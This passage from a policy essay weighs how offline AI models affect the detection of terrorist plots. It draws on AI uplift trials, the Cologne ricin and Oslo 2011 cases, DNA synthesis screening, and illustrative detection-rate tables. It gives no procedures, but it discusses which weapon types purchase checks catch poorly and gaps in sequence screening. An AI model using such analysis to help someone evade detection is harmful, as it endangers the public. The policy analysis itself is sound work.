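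No published trial seems to have tested novices doing lab work with help from 2026 models. The claim that newer models make up for novices' lack of practical skill is plausible, but so far it is based on tests of the models' advice.

One reason is that trials are slow. An essay by one of the Boston trial's researchers, published by METR (2026), says a team of four worked on the trial for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The essay proposes a large trial about every six months. Jasper Götting of SecureBio suggests a cheaper addition, which is to record where AI helped or misled a trial's participants and turn those moments into questions for later models. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) explains that researchers could then estimate how much a new model would help novices without repeating the trial. The estimate would depend on the earlier participants'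 difficulties still being the important ones for novices using the new model.

### What this implies for a model at home

The bench trials used hosted models, so their results apply only indirectly to locally run models. On biology questions, the retrained gpt-oss-120b roughly matched o3, one of the best models in the Boston trial, and the best models that run on a single gaming card probably match it by now. Nobody appears to have tested whether these small models give laboratory advice as good as o3's. If they do, the Boston trial is a rough guide to what a novice could gain from a good home model today, which is probably a modest improvement in laboratory work, though a larger one is possible.

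An offline user might get less help than the trial's participants, who could switch between several leading models, search the web and watch videos. They found the videos most useful. Someone who gives up the internet for secrecy loses all of these, and gpt-oss can't read a photograph of a failed experiment. The trial's models already had their misuse classifiers off, so adding an unrestricted version to the comparison would not by itself raise the estimate much.

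The trial's results came out in February 2026, when models run on home machines may already have been reaching the level of those it tested. Any warning from a trial of today's hosted models could likewise come too late to inform decisions about releasing open weights. The METR essay argues that a delay of some months is acceptable for closed models because their developers can strengthen the safeguards afterwards, but that this reasoning fails for releases that cannot be rolled back. Developers of very capable open-weight models would need to run such a trial before publishing the weights.

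The Boston trial cost $1.9 million, a small fraction of the cost of training a leading model. Most of that cost is fixed, so testing another model would add fairly little. The most useful addition would be a group using an unrestricted model on a laptop without internet access, which would show how much practical help an attacker gives up by going offline.

Even that result would apply mainly to biology, and no public trial seems to have measured whether AI helps novices build bombs. The bench trials also did not test whether novices could obtain a laboratory and materials, which an attacker working alone would have to do before starting any practical work. The organisers in Boston supplied the laboratory and everything in it.

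## The Cologne ricin plot, DNA orders and detection by purchases

A seller, a customs officer or a neighbour may notice an attacker who is gathering equipment and materials, so people who worry about offline models often expect detection to shift back to the physical world. Alexe (2026) notes in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* that intelligence services have traditionally watched for signs such as unusual purchases and suspicious laboratory activity. In her view, AI doesn't remove the physical obstacles, but a model on a private machine can hide the learning that comes before them.

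In two European cases, information about a purchase reached the security services before any attack. German police arrested a man in Cologne in 2018 while he was still preparing. In Norway, the security service had the attacker's name for more than seven months but had not looked into it by the time he killed 77 people in July 2011.

### Cologne, 2018

In March 2020 a court in Düsseldorf found a 31-year-old Tunisian, a sympathiser of Islamic State, guilty of producing a biological weapon and planning a serious act of violence, and sentenced him to ten years in prison. The court's spokesman, quoted by Taipei Times (2020), said the man had ordered materials online for a bomb containing the poison ricin.

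The fullest account of how the German authorities detected him is an August 2018 article from the Combating Terrorism Center, which draws on prosecutors' statements, a state interior minister's briefing and interviews with security officials. The authorities had noticed him before they knew of any purchase. In December 2017 city officials told the police that he had reported his passport lost, and the police suspected he had travelled to a war zone. The domestic intelligence agency learned that he had twice tried to reach Syria. In January his wife reported him for domestic violence, then withdrew the complaint.

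In the spring of 2018 a foreign intelligence service warned Germany about his online purchases. The Combating Terrorism Center identifies the service as British, while the Jamestown Foundation's *Foiled Ricin Plot Raises Specter of More Sophisticated IS-Inspired Attacks* says it was American. A member of the public also reported him as a probable Islamic State sympathiser. The authorities tapped his phone, watched him around the clock and arrested him on 12 June.

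The Combating Terrorism Center concludes that the police could prevent a possible attack only because intelligence services had flagged the purchases. Officials told the German broadcaster DW, however, that the foreign warning had not been conclusive enough to act on, and the head of domestic intelligence said the tip from the public had helped to confirm their suspicions. Both accounts can be true, because the purchases may have set him apart from many other suspected sympathisers, and the tip and the attempted journeys may have made the purchases look suspicious rather than merely odd.

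The ricin in his flat was not enough to show what he intended to do. Just after the arrest, prosecutors said they had no evidence of a specific plan of attack, according to the Belgian broadcaster BRF. Establishing one took a much longer investigation and a trial.

None of these accounts credits a seller with raising the alarm. The foreign service found the purchases through electronic surveillance, so the clue came from what he had done online, even though the goods were physical. An attacker who keeps his AI conversations on his own computer still leaves records with shops, banks and delivery companies, but those records can help detect him only if somebody looks at them.

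He also had help that a local model might now replace. He had probably followed instructions that a jihadist group posted online, and two people suspected of links to Islamic State allegedly advised him over the messaging app Telegram. If he had asked a model on his own machine instead, investigators would have lost the chance to find him through those contacts, but his purchases and his attempts to reach Syria would still have been visible.

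A more recent ricin case did involve a chatbot. In November 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat disrupted a plot in which a doctor had allegedly tried to make ricin under the direction of an Islamic State handler. Alexe reports that the doctor used search engines and at least one publicly available chatbot to research materials and suppliers. If a company ran that chatbot, it could have seen him preparing to buy before any seller did. Alexe doesn't mention a warning from any such company.

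The Cologne case is good evidence that purchases can expose a plot, but weaker evidence that exposing this one prevented a massacre. Alexe cites a count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents worldwide since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties, because the poison was generally crude. Experts also consider a working ricin bomb very difficult to make.

### Oslo, 2011

The attacker in Norway bombed the government quarter in Oslo and then shot people at a youth camp on the island of Utøya. The country's official inquiry, 22. juli-kommisjonen (2012), reconstructed what happened to the one warning that contained his name.

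In November 2010 customs authorities in many countries began a joint operation, Global Shield, to monitor trade in chemicals that can be used in explosives. A Norwegian customs adviser noticed that a private individual had imported one of these chemicals, and looked up who else had paid the same foreign company. On 3 December he sent the importer's name to the security service, PST, with a list of 41 people who had paid the company. The list included the future attacker, whose payment was the smallest.

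Three days later the adviser forwarded more emails. Postal staff had become worried about similar parcels, and the civil protection agency recommended telling the police.

PST checked the importer against its own register and found nothing, but it did not check the 41 other names. One section turned the case down because that section handled exports, not imports, and managers spent months discussing whether purchases of legal chemicals deserved any priority. At the end of April 2011 they gave the file to an officer who was about to take ten weeks of leave and holiday, and it was still unprocessed when the bomb exploded.

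The commission strongly criticised this delay but did not find that PST could or should have identified the attacker. An earlier American customs report, however, suggested that better coordination between the Norwegian police and customs could have stopped him, according to NewsInEnglish.no's *Attacks could have been prevented* (2011).

PST's review of its own work, *Evalueringsrapport* (2012), reconstructs what a check of the 41 names would have found. Police records mentioned 22 of them. Three had a known connection with explosives, and about a third legally owned guns. The attacker also owned guns, but he was not among those who stood out, and PST thinks the list would not realistically have led to him.

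PST has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the commission thought the review relied too much on the service's usual methods. A broader search of customs and postal records could have shown that he was also buying equipment suited to an armed attack. Those purchases, together with his gun licences and what he wrote online, might have justified a closer look. The commission accepted that this would have taken a lot of persistence and strained the confidentiality rules for customs data. PST adds that it would have had to investigate the other 40 people just as thoroughly.

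After the attack, PST did something similar. It contacted 139 people, mostly customers of companies the attacker had dealt with, and twelve of them gave some cause for concern. PST gave special attention to two people it suspected of buying chemicals for explosives, and the police arrested one of them. Both were on the list from December 2010, so that list was worth following up, even if it would not have led to the attacker.

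PST saw more promise in asking sellers to report customers who seemed odd. In May 2011 the attacker bought a common farm product, and PST considers it quite possible that a seller in such a scheme would have reported him. Local officers might then have visited the farm where he was making the bomb. PST doesn't know how many useless reports the scheme would have produced, but a seller who talks to a customer may notice things that a list of payments doesn't show.

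A report of a purchase seems most useful to someone who knows something else about the buyer. In Cologne the intelligence agency already had reasons to worry about the buyer, while in Oslo the security service had only a name and a small payment. OpenAI's reviewers had a similar difficulty before the Tumbler Ridge shooting because they had the conversations but not the police history.

### Where materials are an obstacle

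How much a purchase can reveal depends on the weapon. The table compares the main kinds of attack in general terms.

| Kind of attack | How far materials hold the attacker back | Where a check on purchases helps |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | Almost completely | Little, because guarding and tracking the material matter more |
| Chemical | A great deal for military agents, less for common industrial chemicals | Where an ingredient has few ordinary buyers |
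| Biological | It varies widely, and skill is often the larger obstacle | Where the attacker has to order DNA or a microbe from a specialist supplier |
| Conventional explosives | Moderately, since many ingredients have everyday uses | Where sellers know what to look for and police follow up |
| Guns, knives and vehicles | Very little, apart from gun laws | Least, apart from checks on gun buyers |

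No terrorist group is known to have built a nuclear weapon. A model could explain the physics to an attacker, but he would still need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to get. Being unable to see an attacker's conversations therefore matters less for nuclear weapons than for any other weapon in the table.

An international treaty and export controls cover the ingredients of the deadliest chemical weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo still made a nerve agent and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but it had money, laboratories and scientifically trained members. A person working alone would find this much harder. Ordinary industrial chemicals are easier to get and have many innocent buyers, so a single purchase is less suspicious.

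Biology is the most uneven category, because some harmful microbes are fairly common while others exist only in a few secure laboratories. In 1984 a cult in Oregon made 751 people ill by contaminating salad bars, and investigators discovered its laboratory only later. In another US case, police raided a microbiologist with white supremacist ties after he had ordered plague bacteria by post. *my best 11,600-word guess*, an online history of biological weapons, describes both cases. It dates the second to 1998 but seems to have merged a 1995 order with a later arrest. Unlike a supermarket, a specialist supplier has few enough customers to ask each one what an order is for.

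Explosives are a harder test for purchase checks, because the ingredients are often ordinary goods and bombings are much more common than chemical or biological attacks. A 2019 European Union regulation restricts sales of some ingredients to the public and requires sellers, including online marketplaces, to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. Norway's security service had wanted similar rules after the 2011 Oslo bombing. Shop staff have to pick out suspicious buyers from among many legitimate customers.

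Checks on purchases probably help most against biological weapons and explosives. Offline models also matter more for these weapons, because an attacker still has something to learn and some chance of getting the materials. Biological weapons also require practical skill, which novices in the laboratory trials often lacked even with AI. A shooting or stabbing requires so little specialist knowledge or material that neither a model nor a purchase check changes much, except where gun laws are strict.

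### Screening DNA orders

Biologists routinely order DNA by sending a sequence, written as a string of letters, to a company that makes the molecule and ships it. Someone building a virus from its genetic sequence would normally have to place such an order.

Synthesis screening begins with software that compares each order with known sequences from dangerous microbes and toxins. Harmful organisms share many genes with harmless relatives, so a match does not prove that an order is dangerous. A specialist therefore examines each match. Tests have found gaps in this software, including for sequences designed with AI, though ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports that researchers patched the gap they had demonstrated.

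The company also tries to confirm that the customer is who he says he is, that he works for a real institution and that the institution has a plausible use for the DNA. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order a sequence that would be alarming if someone wanted it sent to a flat. This check works equally well whether the customer got his advice from ChatGPT, an offline model or a textbook.

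A supplier who follows up on a suspicious order may be able to stop the person who placed it. The supplier can ask for an explanation, refuse the order and report it, and American guidance directs suppliers to the FBI. Records also matter because a customer who looks harmless may later become a suspect. Refusing an order without reporting it would block that order but leave the police unaware of the customer, much as OpenAI's ban did in the Tumbler Ridge case.

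ScholarPeer's article summarises an August 2026 report by RAND, which proposes nine overlapping defences against biological attacks that use AI. RAND's analysts think cutting off information and materials may stop a lone person with little training, but that governments have to deter a state programme. If open-weight models make information harder to cut off, stopping such a person will depend more on controlling materials. However, the report considers only events at least about ten times as bad as COVID-19, so it is a poor guide to smaller plots like the one in Cologne.

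RAND also suggests combining warning signs from AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies, because each may be unable to recognise a threat from its own information. A DNA company might receive one slightly strange order from a person whose chatbot conversations would reveal its purpose. If that person uses an offline model, no AI company can see those conversations, and the order has to look suspicious by itself or alongside other records to be noticed. RAND expects the hardest of its nine defences to take more than four years to build, and several would be weaker if the United States acted alone.

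### The law on synthesis screening

At the start of 2026, no general law in force in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom required every DNA supplier to screen its orders and customers. Many large suppliers did so voluntarily under an industry group's rules. Other laws restrict who may hold or export certain dangerous microbes, but they don't require suppliers to check each DNA order.

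In the United States, the White House published a framework in 2024 under which researchers with federal funding would buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened. In May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. A funding condition does not directly bind a supplier whose customers receive no federal money, and a lone attacker is unlikely to have a federal grant. Bills in Congress would have placed a duty to screen on the suppliers themselves.

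The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would require suppliers of certain synthetic DNA to screen orders and check that customers have a legitimate need. The European Parliament and the member states had to agree to the proposal before it could become law. The British government had issued voluntary screening guidance in October 2024.

Any of the three may have changed its rules later in 2026. But in September, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) still described American oversight of high-risk biology as a patchwork of laws and agencies. National rules also have limited reach, because a customer refused in one country can try a supplier in another. A duty to report refused orders would help if authorities shared the reports, because a refusal in one country would then serve as a warning in others.

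### How much purchase checks would have to improve

The calculation below shows how much purchase checks would have to improve if providers could no longer see attackers' conversations. Its percentages are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose the provider would catch 10% of plots, purchases would reveal 50%, and other people, such as relatives or informants, would reveal 30%. If these checks are independent, the share of plots that all of them miss is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 31.5%. Without the provider, that share rises to 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%. Purchase checks would have to catch 55% of plots instead of 50% to bring it back to 31.5%.

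The loss is much larger if the provider was good at detecting plots. If it would have caught half of them, 17.5% of plots go undetected when it can see how attackers use the model, and 35% when it can't. Purchase checks would then have to catch 75% of plots to make up the difference.

| Plots the provider catches | Unseen with the provider | Unseen without it | Purchase detection needed to make up the loss |
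|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31.5% | 35% | 55% |
| 30% | 24.5% | 35% | 65% |
| 50% | 17.5% | 35% | 75% |

The few publicly known referrals don't show which row is closest to the truth. The table also covers only the case in which every attacker goes offline. If only a fifth of them do, the unseen share rises from 31.5% to 32.2% in the first row and from 17.5% to 21% in the last. These smaller increases are probably more realistic for now, since most known attackers have used ordinary chatbots.

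The calculation looks worse for plots that involve no unusual purchase. If the provider catches 10% of these plots and friends, relatives and informants catch 30%, 63% go undetected, compared with 70% without the provider. Better purchase checks cannot make up the difference, so the friends, relatives and informants would have to catch 37%, or 65% if the provider had been catching half.

Oslo shows that an alert doesn't guarantee that the plotter will be caught. Suppose customs officers and sellers report 80% of plots and the police stop 62.5% of those, which gives the 50% in the example. To raise the total to 55%, the police would have to stop about 69% of the reported plots. To raise it to 75%, they would have to stop about 94%, which no police force is likely to manage. More reports might not help much either if the office receiving them already can't handle the ones it has.

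### Why the checks are not independent

The multiplication is valid only if being missed by one check doesn't change a plot's chance of being missed by another. That is unlikely, because the same person uses the chatbot, buys the materials and talks to his friends, and how careful he is may affect whether he gives himself away in each case.

Suppose half of all plotters are careless and half are careful. In the next table the average for each check is the same as before.

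| Illustrative rates | Careless plotters | Careful plotters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught by the provider | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Caught through purchases | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Caught through other people | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Unseen with the provider | 8% | 72% | 40% |
| Unseen without the provider | 10% | 72% | 41% |

The checks now miss 40% of plots instead of 31.5%, but losing the provider adds only one percentage point instead of 3.5. Most of the people the provider would have caught were careless enough for someone else to notice them anyway. If the provider caught 90% of the careless plotters and 10% of the careful ones, an average of 50%, losing it would add about eight points instead of 17.5. The simple calculation may therefore overstate both the protection lost with the provider and the effectiveness of the remaining checks.

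In the Cologne case, however, officials could not act on the purchase warning alone, and the tip from the public helped to confirm it. When two weak signals are persuasive only together, losing either can lose the case. A provider's report that seemed too vague to justify an arrest might still have helped the police decide which of 41 buyers to visit first.

An offline model could also replace some of the people who might otherwise give a plot away. The Cologne plotter had human advisers, and anyone who advises an attacker may inform on him or already be under surveillance. Suppose using a model lowers the share of plots caught through other people from 30% to 20%. In the first example, 40% of plots would then go unseen without the provider, and purchase checks would have to catch about 61% instead of 55% to make up for both losses.
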